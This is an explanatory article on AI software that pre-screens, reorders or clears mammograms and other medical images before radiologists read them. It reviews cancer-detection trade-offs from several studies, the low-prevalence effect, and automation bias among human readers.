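# AI pre-screening that filters or reorders cases before human review

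## What pre-screening does to a caseload

In pre-screening, software examines every case in a batch before any person looks at one. The cases can be mammograms, chest X-rays, cervical smears, photographs of the retina, or anything else that people sort into normal and abnormal in large numbers. The software scores each case for how likely it is to contain what the service is looking for. The score determines how soon a specialist opens the case, what note comes with it, how many specialists read it and, in some services, whether anyone reads it at all. Without pre-screening, a specialist opens the cases in roughly the order they arrive and gives an opinion on each. The most evidence comes from medical imaging, and breast screening has the most complete figures.

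### Reordering, labelling, fewer readers, no reader

The mildest use is reordering. A program looks for emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, and moves suspect scans up the worklist, the queue of cases waiting for a human reader. People still read every scan. Under the US regulation's definition of these products, as reproduced by FindLaw, the software "does not remove cases from a reading queue". Reordering does change waiting times, because a case that moves up pushes others down, including any emergency that the program failed to flag.

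Labelling also leaves the queue intact, but it attaches a verdict such as "probably normal" to each case, so the reader sees the AI's opinion before starting the review.

Cutting the number of readers makes sense where two people read each case. Most European breast screening uses double reading, in which two radiologists judge the same mammogram independently and colleagues settle the doubtful ones in a consensus meeting. Software can send the low-scoring mammograms to one radiologist and keep two for the rest. Clearing, or rule-out, goes furthest, because the program closes the case as normal without human review.

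In *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022) estimated how far apart these last two would be in Norway. They ran a commercial program called Transpara on the images from 122,969 examinations from 2009 to 2018, all double read. It gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. They then used the radiologists' recorded decisions to simulate what would have happened if the scores had determined who read what.

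| Arrangement | Readings saved | Cancers found at screening | Women recalled for more tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers for everything | 0% | 752 | 3,896 |
| One reader for scores 1–5, two for the rest | 25% | 747 | 3,749 |
| One reader for scores 1–7, two for the rest | 35% | 746 | 3,614 |
| No reader for scores 1–5, two for the rest | 50% | 735 | 3,201 |
| No reader for scores 1–7, two for the rest | 70% | 719 | 2,564 |
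| No reader for scores 1–9, two for the rest | 90% | 653 | 1,437 |

With one radiologist on the low-scoring half, the programme loses 5 cancers. With none it loses 17, and saves twice as many readings. (Readings are not hours. Larsen and colleagues expect the high-scoring examinations that remain to take longer each.)

### Why services want it

Nearly all screening work confirms that healthy people are healthy. About 99.4% of Norwegian screening examinations end with a negative result. The UK performs 2.2 million screening mammograms a year, each read by two people (Hickman, Baxter and Gilbert, 2021, *Adoption of artificial intelligence in breast imaging*). The standard remedies for missed cancers, a second reader and three-dimensional imaging, both multiply the amount of reading (Raya-Povedano, 2023, *AI in breast cancer screening*).

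The UK is short of 2,313 full-time consultant radiologists, or 32% of what it needs, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The College forecasts a 40% shortfall by 2030. Over the past five years, complex imaging grew by 5.9% a year, while the workforce that interprets it grew by 3.9%.

The same census helps explain the interest in AI that clears cases instead of only assisting the reader. Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI. More than half use it to support image interpretation, and of those nearly three-quarters report no effect on workload. That is unsurprising if the tool marks up an image that a radiologist must read anyway. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) summarises interviews in which some radiologists in Denmark and Kenya imagined software that filters out normal films so that senior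 staff could concentrate on the difficult ones.

### Ten thousand mammograms

Suppose a service takes 10,000 mammograms and 60 of the women have breast cancer. Software scores every mammogram, and the service treats those that score below a chosen threshold as normal. The software clears 6,000 mammograms this way, including three from women with cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
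| Cleared by software | 3 | 5,997 | 6,000 |
| Passed to readers | 57 | 3,943 | 4,000 |
| All | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that contain the thing sought, here 60 in 10,000, or 0.6%. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that a test classifies as abnormal. The software passes on 57 of the 60 cancers, so its sensitivity is 95%. Specificity is the share of normal cases that a test classifies as normal, here 5,997 of 9,940, or about 60%. A radiologist with 60% specificity would send four in ten healthy women for further tests, which would be unacceptable. The same specificity is tolerable in a filter because a person still reads the mammograms of the 3,943 healthy women it passes on.

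Pre-screening raises the prevalence of cancer in the readers' list 2.4 times, from about one in 167 mammograms to one in 70 (57 cancers in 4,000 cases). Researchers call such a list enriched. The change may matter a good deal, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Real filters enrich lists in about this way. Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, split 9,581 Swedish examinations roughly in half by Transpara score. The low-scoring half contained 1.4 cancers per thousand examinations, and the high-scoring half contained 13.6.

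Vendors and researchers like to quote a rule-out product's negative predictive value, the share of cleared cases that really are normal. In the example it is 5,997 of 6,000, or 99.95%. But when a disease is this rare, almost any set of cases is almost entirely normal. If the service had cleared 6,000 mammograms at random, about 36 would have contained a cancer, and the negative predictive value would still have been 99.4%.

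Real data show that a high negative predictive value can mean little. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, applied an open-source model called Mirai to 114,229 mammograms from one US centre, 864 of them from women with a cancer diagnosis within a year. At one threshold, the model would have cleared 75% of the mammograms, including 223 of the 864 with cancer, yet its negative predictive value was 99.74%. It is more informative to compare the share of cancers cleared with the share of cases cleared, which was 5% against 60% in the worked example and 26% against 75% for Mirai.

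All of these figures depend on who counts as having cancer. Screening services do not biopsy women who look healthy, so researchers either count only the cancers radiologists found or wait a year or two and add interval cancers, those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next is due. In the review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, prevalence was 0.64 to 0.71% in studies that counted only the cancers radiologists found and 0.71 to 1.22% in studies that added interval cancers. The 60 cancers in the example include the ones readers would miss.

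### Two filters in a row

Human readers miss many cancers. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021), a review for the UK's national screening committee, reports that screening misses 15 to 35% of cancers. Suppose that in the example, readers working alone found 45 of the 60 cancers, or 75%.

When software clears cases without human review, a cancer is detected only if the software passes it on and a reader then catches it. Adding such a filter therefore cannot lead to extra detections unless the readers get better.

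Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, explain in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* how pre-screening affects the usual test of these products. Researchers take old mammograms with the radiologists' decisions on file, count as negative those the software would have cleared, and recompute the results. Sensitivity can only fall or stay level, because any cancers that radiologists caught among the cleared cases are now missed. Specificity can only rise or stay level, because any false alarms among them are removed. In a US simulation that Fan and colleagues re-examined, clearing 19% of mammograms lowered sensitivity from 90.6 to 90.1% and raised specificity from 93.5 to 94.2%, which leaves unclear whether the service improved overall.

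### Gross loss and net loss

The three cancers that the software cleared are the gross loss. The readers would have missed some of them anyway, so the net loss is the number they would have caught. If they would have caught two of the three, the service now detects 43 cancers instead of 45.

Two of three is a plausible guess, because software and people tend to miss the same cancers. In the US data, radiologists had caught 716 of the 864 cancers, or 83%. They had caught a smaller share of the cancers that Mirai would have cleared: 30 of 49 (61%) at a threshold that removes 36% of the caseload, and 141 of 223 (63%) at one that removes 75%. The overlap was stronger in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which studied a sample with extra cancers added. Clearing the examinations with scores of 1 to 5 would have excluded from review 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found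 and 74 of the 305 interval cancers.

Those 74 still matter, even though the software did no worse with them than existing practice, in which radiologists had already let those women go home. A sharper reader with an enriched list might have caught a few of them, but can't once the software has cleared them. An omission error usually means that someone failed to act because the automation raised no alert. When software clears cases, the omission is part of the workflow, because no one reviews them.

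Studies that count only the cancers found at screening can show losses from pre-screening but not gains, and the losses vary even for the same range of scores. When examinations with Transpara scores of 1 to 5 were cleared, the cancers lost were 7 of 68 (10%) in the Swedish examinations, 5 of 114 (4%) in a German set in the review by Freeman and colleagues, and 17 of 752 (2%) in the Norwegian replay. The software versions were 1.4.0, 1.6.0 and 1.7.0 respectively, so the program may have improved. But the populations also differ, and the first two percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 7 and 5 lost cancers. Of the seven cancers lost in the Swedish examinations, three were small tumours with an excellent prognosis, but three measured 20 mm, and a panel of radiologists judged six clearly visible.

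### What the readers have to make up

To get back to 45 detections, the readers in the example must find 79% of the 57 cancers that reach them, up from 75%. Their list still includes 14 of the 15 cancers they used to miss, and they need to catch two of those. This seems within reach, since they now see a cancer every 70 mammograms and have 6,000 fewer to read.

As the threshold rises, readers quite suddenly lose the ability to make up the net loss in detected cancers, because each step up adds to the loss and leaves fewer formerly missed cancers for them to find. In Bernstein and colleagues' counts, clearing 36% of cases produces a net loss of 30 and leaves 129 formerly missed cancers on the readers' list, so readers would have to find 23% of those to break even. Clearing 75% produces a net loss of 141 and leaves only 66, so even perfect reading would not make up the loss. With Mirai, readers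 reach that point when about 60% of the caseload is cleared, and a better model would push it higher. Bernstein and colleagues describe the 36% cut as adding no missed cancers overall, but they assume that readers would catch 30% of the cancers they formerly missed, a figure they chose for illustration and call hypothetical.

The 75% cut comes from Youden's J, a standard statistical method that picks the score where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. It gives a point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. That is odd for a filter, because a false alarm takes a few moments of a radiologist's time, while a false clearance can delay a woman's diagnosis.

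Fan and colleagues try to state the bargain openly. They weigh each outcome by its value and define relative utility as

(value of a found cancer − value of a missed one) ÷ (value of a correct all-clear − value of a false recall).

An earlier US estimate puts this at 162, and Fan and colleagues derive 111 for European double reading. A filter therefore pays, by this measure, only if it spares at least that many healthy women a recall for each cancer it loses. In the Norwegian replay, clearing the lower half spares 678 healthy women and loses 17 cancers, about 40 to 1. Clearing 90% gives about 24 to 1. Fan and colleagues accordingly find lower utility at every Norwegian cut, though the drop is only around 10% at the deepest. (They list the cuts as 30, 50 and 70% of patients. Larsen and colleagues' own figures are 50, 70 and 90%, which makes the trade look better than Fan and colleagues present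 it.)

This calculation is only a rough guide. Its exchange rate between missed cancers and false recalls is based on the assumption that experienced radiologists already balance the two ideally. It also gives no value to the radiologists' time, and saving that time is the reason for buying the software.

The simulations also share what Fan and colleagues call the assumption of consistent behaviour, which is that a radiologist makes the same decisions on the 4,000 remaining mammograms as she did when they were mixed in with the full 10,000. Fan and colleagues doubt this. They expect readers to shift their decision criterion, the amount of evidence they need before calling a case abnormal, as prevalence rises, and they treat the simulated result as a minimum that real readers should exceed. It is a minimum only if readers shift their criterion in the right direction and read as carefully as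 before. None of the four studies of AI triage that Freeman and colleagues reviewed had measured what radiologists did with a filtered list.

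## Experiments on rare targets: how prevalence changes what people miss

Psychologists can test how people treat a filtered list by controlling how often a target appears in a laboratory task. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had untrained volunteers look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background, much like a suitcase on an airport scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

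People who rarely see a tool get less practice at recognising one, but Wolfe and colleagues found that this didn't explain the result. When they controlled for the number of targets people had seen, people still missed 41% of targets when they were rare and 11% when they were common. In another experiment that mixed targets of different frequency, people missed 11% of the most common kind, 25% of a less common kind and 52% of the rarest. Boredom is a poor explanation for this, since it should have affected every kind alike.

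Wolfe (2016) recounts in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that the volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. He gives the lowest prevalence as 2%, while other accounts give 1%. When his group made targets very common in later experiments, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

### The same cancers, read twice

Radiologists looking for cancer differ greatly from students looking for tools. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms under fictitious names to the screening workload of a US hospital. Fifty showed a cancer, and 50 came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported noticing that a planted case was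 out of place. The cases were added slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single sitting of about three hours, knowing that it was an experiment. The radiologists had missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but they missed only 12% of the same cancers in the enriched sitting. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy women's mammograms in the clinic and 27% in the sitting, a difference that could be due to chance.

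The clinic readers had missed fifteen cancers. All six readers in the sitting found the same seven of those, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all fifteen were detectable. According to Wolfe, cytologists reading cervical smears and newly trained airport screeners show similar effects.

The two readings differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues concede. Each planted case had a single reader in the clinic, so the 30% describes the whole practice rather than any one radiologist. The laboratory reading was also plainly an exercise. The researchers argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have worked against their result. That's a fair point, but a radiologist in an exercise also has less reason to avoid false alarms, because no healthy woman will get a frightening letter. A cleaner experiment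 is close to impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary list had cancer, and nobody will read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory.

### Seeing better or calling more

A reader who misses fewer cancers may have become better at telling cancer from normal tissue, or may simply have started to call more things cancer. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every case gives the reader some amount of evidence of abnormality. Abnormal cases give more on average, but the ranges overlap, so the reader has to set her decision criterion somewhere. Moving it trades misses against false alarms. The distance between the abnormal and the normal cases is a separate matter. Psychologists call it discriminability and write it d′. Two formulas recover both quantities from a reader's results:

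d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

c = [z(specificity) − z(sensitivity)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2. A d′ of zero means the reader does no better than guessing. The criterion, c, is positive for a strict reader, who wants a lot of evidence before flagging anything, and negative for a lenient one.

In the clinic, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%, which gives a discriminability (d′) of 1.4 and a criterion (c) of +0.2. In the enriched sitting, with 88% and 73%, d′ was 1.8 and c was −0.3. The criterion loosened, as one would expect when a list contains many cancers, and discriminability seems to have improved a little. If only the criterion had changed, catching 88% of the cancers would have meant false alarms on 42% of the healthy women instead of 27%. The improvement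 is encouraging for pre-screening, but the estimate is uncertain because the set included only 50 healthy women.

### Why people miss rare targets

One possible explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare is that they press the wrong button out of habit. Someone who has answered "nothing there" eighty times in a row may press the button again before finishing the search. Researchers can test this by letting people correct their last answer. In a summary of these tests, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that this removes the effect in some simple searches but not in difficult ones. Mammograms are surely difficult searches, so such slips probably explain little of what radiologists miss.

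People might instead stop looking too soon, answering "nothing there" quickly and perhaps never looking at the part of the picture that contains the target. Or they might look straight at the target, find it ambiguous and dismiss it, because experience has taught them that ambiguous things usually turn out to be nothing. This strict criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses. In an influential model by Wolfe and Michael Van Wert, rarity has both effects, making people stricter about each item they inspect and quicker to give up on the whole picture.

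The evidence for the strict criterion is stronger than the evidence for early quitting. If people missed targets because they quit early, forcing them to search for longer should reduce misses, but in difficult tasks it does not. In Chen and Howe's experiments, raising prevalence loosened the criterion both times, but it made people search empty pictures for longer only when the target was easy to tell from the background.

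Low prevalence may make experts stricter in a different way from beginners. Trueblood (2019) reported a study in which people looked for blasts, a type of immature cell, in images of blood cells. Prevalence changed how readily people called a cell a blast, but not how well they could tell blasts from other cells. She and her co-workers fitted a model of how evidence builds up before a person decides. In that model, novices showed a response bias, a lean towards one answer whatever the image, whereas experts showed a perceptual bias, meaning that the evidence they drew from the same cell depended on how common blasts were. If that holds for radiologists, a memo telling them to stay alert on a list with few abnormal cases may not do much, because they would already be seeing the images differently.

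Rarity doesn't always make people miss more targets. In some simple sorting tasks, people broaden a category when its members become rare and accept things they would earlier have rejected. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, link the difference to feedback. Radiologists get some feedback, but it is late and incomplete. They hear about the women they recall but seldom about the ones they send home.

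### Radiologists who showed little or no effect

Several experiments with radiologists found little or no effect of prevalence. In 2003 David Gur and his co-workers had 14 readers interpret cases at five levels of prevalence, and found no significant difference in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a reader ranks abnormal cases above normal ones across all possible criteria. It cannot detect a reader who has only become stricter about calling cases abnormal, because she still ranks the cases in the same order. In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment* (2007), Gur, Bandos and colleagues re-analysed the readings and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, in a way that Evans and colleagues consider consistent with a shifted criterion. The 2003 result is therefore good evidence that prevalence does not affect discriminability in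 the laboratory, but it does not show that radiologists miss the same share of cancers at every prevalence.

Other teams kept the cases the same and changed what they told readers about prevalence. Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays twice, 15 of them abnormal, and told them a different number were abnormal each time. Accuracy stayed the same, but the radiologists looked longer and at more places when they expected more abnormal films. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reports reading times from two studies of this design. Readers spent 8 to 10 seconds on normal films when they expected 30% of films to be abnormal and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73%.

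In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016) also varied the prevalence that participants expected. They showed 13 trainee radiologists ten short videos of the inside of the bowel, built from CT scans, half of which contained a polyp. The trainees found 71% of the polyps when they believed the prevalence was 20%, 86% when they believed it was 50% and 75% when they believed it was 80%. Nearly all the eye-movement measures stayed about the same. The drop at 20% looks like a prevalence effect, but the drop at 80% does not, and two hard videos probably account for most of both. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists flagged too much on chest X-rays when the clinical history led them to expect more disease.

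Reed's and Fanshawe's teams never announced a prevalence below 20%, which is more than thirty times the rate of cancer in a screening programme, and 30 films are too few for a reader to learn that disease is rare. In the tool experiments, most of the increase in misses came as prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, so a null result at 20% is weak evidence about a real screening list.

### Planting known targets

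If rarity causes misses, a service could make cancers less rare by adding known cases to the list. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where the scanner inserts fake guns and explosives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in the laboratory, including pairing up searchers and forcing slower answers. The only one that helped was giving people short bursts in which targets were common and they learned after each answer whether they had been right.

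In the luggage version of that experiment, people searched 1,000 X-rays at 2% prevalence, interspersed with ten blocks of 40 at 50%. They missed no more targets at 2% than at 50%, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) did not change. Later studies with cytologists and airport screeners did find a gain in d′. The effect of a high-prevalence block fades within a few dozen images.

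Chen and Howe looked for a lasting way to reduce misses without adding to the reading workload. They compared two ways of using the same effort. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements, as in breast screening in Victoria, Australia. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a target, with feedback. The extra images raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Students first looked for a rotated letter T. In a second experiment, they looked for a fuzzy-edged disc, a crude stand-in for a malignant tumour, and had to ignore sharp-edged discs.

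Planted targets helped the students find more of the real ones in both experiments. With the discs, though, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was no better than under double reading. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the idea to a clinical trial but ended up advising against one.

Newer experiments were more favorable to the idea, though the benefit depended on which targets were planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 planted images with 250 real ones, only a tenth of which contained a T. Students found more of the real Ts and raised no more false alarms. The team then asked people to find either a T or an O, and varied which letter was planted. When every planted target was a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os.

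Eye tracking helped explain why. The students looked first at items that resembled the letter they had been seeing most. They inspected about as many items as before, 16.8 on average against 16.5, so they had not become more thorough. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at and dismissed hardly changed.

The results of the letter experiments and the disc experiment probably differ because a T is unambiguous once seen, so steering the eyes towards it only helps. With ambiguous targets, planting mostly makes people readier to say yes. Breast cancers are often ambiguous, and they appear as lumps, specks of calcium and distortions of the surrounding tissue, so a planted set would have to imitate all of these. Wolfe wrote in 2016 that his group had not yet had the chance to try its bursts in radiology.

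Like planting targets, pre-screening raises the share of cases with a target, but it has the clear advantage that these are real cancers that need to be found. It may have the same drawback to a lesser degree, since the cancers in an enriched list are the kinds the software recognises, and readers could become tuned to those.

### An enriched list of mammograms

In the closest thing to a direct test, three breast radiologists in Sweden read 758 screening mammograms that Karolinska University Hospital had taken between 2010 and 2013. Half came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, and half from healthy women. Nobody told the radiologists the proportion. They followed the normal Swedish routine of double reading and consensus discussion. At least six weeks later, they read all the mammograms again with a commercial AI program that scored each examination and marked suspicious spots.

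The researchers already had the decisions that the original screeners had made about the same women, in an ordinary list where cancer was rare.

| | Cancers found (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | +0.9 |
| Enriched list | 307 | 124 | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Enriched list with AI advice | 284 | 53 | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | +0.2 |

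The criterion moved from very strict to slightly lenient. The researchers think the radiologists gradually realised how much cancer the list contained and adjusted their criterion without meaning to.

But d′ also fell by almost half, so on these measures the readers did not only shift their criterion. If they had, they could have reached a sensitivity of 81% while recalling about 23 healthy women, rather than the 124 they did recall.

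Other differences between the rows, besides rarity, could easily explain the lower d′. The study radiologists were not the original screeners. They had no earlier mammograms for comparison, no biopsy history and no note of symptoms, all of which help a reader dismiss a harmless abnormality. They also worked in a laboratory, and Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found that radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory on the same mammograms.

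The d′ results are also uncertain because the formula assumes that the evidence from cancers varies as much as the evidence from healthy breasts. Cancers that came to light over two years probably vary far more, from obvious tumours to ones that nobody could have seen at the time. If their spread were nearly three times as wide, which is a big difference but perhaps not an absurd one, one group of readers could have produced both results by moving only the criterion. The loosened criterion is the solid finding, but prevalence may explain little or none of the loss of discriminability.

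AI advice moved the readers part of the way back toward calling fewer cases suspicious. The researchers had set the program's threshold to match an average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening, which was strict for a list that was half cancer. After seeing the AI's opinion, one reader changed 66 cases from suspicious to normal and two from normal to suspicious. Another changed 102 and four. As a team, they missed 39 cancers that they had found unaided and found 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23, while recalling 71 fewer healthy women. The mean time to a decision for a double reading fell from 21 to 13 seconds, but the AI session always came second, so some of that drop may have come from familiarity with the cases.

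### At realistic levels of enrichment

Filtering raises the prevalence of cancer in the remaining cases, but not to 50%. In the worked example of 10,000 mammograms, clearing 60% of them raised prevalence from 0.6% to 1.4%. Evans and colleagues thought readers would not notice a rise of this size. Their planted cases tripled prevalence, from 0.3% to 1%, and they judged that change unlikely to matter.

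The tool experiments allow a rough, more hopeful guess. Misses fell by 14 percentage points between 1% and 10% prevalence. If every tenfold rise has the same effect, a 2.4-fold rise would cut misses by about five points, only slightly more than the four points that readers in the worked example needed to gain to make up for the cancers the software cleared. The guess also relies on results from untrained volunteers and applies them to a range of prevalence that the experiment barely covered.

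Filtering out more cases would allow a larger prevalence effect. In the Norwegian replay, the top tenth of examinations held 653 of the 752 cancers found at screening, a prevalence of about 5%. Readers might well behave differently at that prevalence, but filtering out the other nine tenths would have missed 99 cancers that radiologists had caught.

A looser criterion also leads to more unnecessary recalls. If the readers of the 4,000 mammograms in the example shifted fully from the original Swedish results to those of the enriched list, they would find about 11 more cancers and recall about 1,230 more healthy women, or about 109 for each additional cancer. That is almost exactly the exchange rate of 111 that Fan and colleagues derived for Europe, so by their measure the benefits and harms would roughly balance. However, no screening programme could handle a recall rate of one in three, and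 the shift would surely be much smaller at 1.4% prevalence.

As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle this, in which the same radiologists read both an unfiltered list and one that software has filtered to a realistic level. It would be expensive because a radiologist must read 4,000 mammograms to see 57 cancers at a prevalence of 1.4%.

### The low-risk list

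When software enriches one list with cancers, cancer becomes rarer in the remaining list. Lång and her co-workers split a set of Swedish examinations in half, and the lower half contained 1.4 cancers per thousand. If people still read such a list, the low-prevalence effect predicts that they will set a stricter criterion, spend less time looking and miss a larger share of the few cancers in it. They should also recall fewer healthy women, which is a benefit.

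Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers of a low-risk list could miss targets at a similar rate, but the comparison is loose because the game's rare items appeared among plenty of other things to find, while targets of every kind are rare in a low-risk list.

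Readers of a low-risk list also know that its cases are low-risk. In the chest X-ray studies, simply being told that prevalence was lower made radiologists spend less time on normal films, and a software label gives them similar information. Results from German breast screening hint that such labels may lead radiologists to miss cancers. Radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 examinations that the AI had tagged "normal" when they could see the tag, and 23 when they could not, though the two groups of examinations were not alike (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* gives the counts).

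This weakens one reassuring result from Norway, the 12 cancers caught by keeping one reader on the lower-scoring half of the caseload. Radiologists caught those 12 when the low-scoring mammograms were mixed in with the rest. A radiologist who knowingly reads only low-scoring mammograms may catch fewer. A service could prevent this by hiding the scores and mixing the low-risk cases back in with the others, but then the single reader would be working at the old prevalence, and the high-risk cases would no longer form an enriched list.

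## Experiments on silent automation: what people miss when no alert appears

A low score from the software can lead to a missed diagnosis in two ways. A radiologist may open the mammogram, see no warning and look less carefully than they otherwise would. Or the software may close the case without any radiologist opening it. Both are omission errors, but better training, a clearer display or a more careful reader can help only if a radiologist opens the mammogram.

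Experiments can study only the cases a reader opens, because a reader who never sees an image gives researchers nothing to measure. Psychologists treat misses that occur when no alert appears as part of automation bias, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe in *Automation Bias* as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term also covers commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong instruction despite better information in plain view.

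### In a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people monitor their instruments less well when a computer also monitors those instruments. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a desktop program from NASA. Their main job was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge drifted into its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and what to press. The researchers warned those students that the aid could fail, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

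Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the full figures.

Over the whole session, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly, about two fewer on the events it failed to announce, and about four fewer on those where it gave wrong instructions. According to the abstract of the published paper, people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this is true only of the events the aid got wrong.

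The 3% figure also makes the unaided students look more vigilant than they were. On the six critical events, the researchers counted any button press as noticing, even a wrong one. They counted only correct presses on the 88 ordinary events, and the unaided students failed on 18% of those events. The same rule applied to both groups on the critical events, so the comparison between 41% and 3% is still valid.

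The students believed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so too much trust in the aid doesn't explain the gap. Students who missed more events were more likely to say that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. The aided students don't seem to have put the spare attention into flying, because their tracking was no better than the unaided group's.

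Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told some of them that they must check every instruction against the gauges, and taught others about omission and commission errors. Half saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. On average, students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%, and neither a partner nor any of the other remedies detectably reduced that figure. Students taught about the errors did follow fewer wrong instructions, 2.6 of six on average, against 3.8 after ordinary training.

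It makes sense that the lesson worked only for wrong instructions, since a missing instruction gives people nothing to check and no cue to remember what they were taught. The word "Verify" could not have helped with omissions because it appeared only when the aid announced something.

The result for pairs is discouraging for double reading, but the experiment only loosely resembles it. The second student was also solving multiplication problems, and both students looked at one screen, whereas two radiologists judge a mammogram separately. But if both radiologists see the same unmarked image, they are no longer fully independent.

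Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the professional pilots in one simulated flight shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not justify doing so.

### Ten mammogram readers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), from Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham, tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme. They had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with a commercial program from Lunit, which scored each suspicious area from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more.

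In the test set, the software had missed 14 cancers among the 40 women with cancer and had wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it, so a typical reader found ten of them unaided and five or six with the software.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched with less effort when the software had not highlighted the right place. The eye-tracking evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that detections dropped. Readers' detections fell by almost half, but their rate of gaze fixations fell only about 6%, from 0.47 a second without the software to 0.44 with it. That rate is averaged over the whole reading, so it doesn't show whether anyone looked at the cancer. Some readers may have looked straight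 at it and dismissed it because it had no mark.

The readers may also have become less willing to recall women in general in the second session. On the healthy women whom the software had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. If they had simply followed the marks, they would have recalled more of these women. The Karolinska radiologists who saw AI advice also mostly changed their answers from suspicious to normal.

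Low scores could be part of the reason, since a reader could easily take a score of 35 out of 100 as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software displayed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without the software, and only two did with it.

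This was a pilot study, and the 39% is based on 14 cancers. The readers had little experience of working with AI, all the marks came from one vendor's program, and the session with software always came second. The order probably doesn't explain the drop, because having seen the cases before should have helped the readers, if it had any effect. Only six cases were both healthy and correctly left unmarked, which is far too few to show how readers treat the most common kind of case in real screening.

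Other studies found similar effects from wrong advice. In an earlier experiment reported by Imaging Technology News (2023), mammogram readers at every level of expertise did worse when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases.

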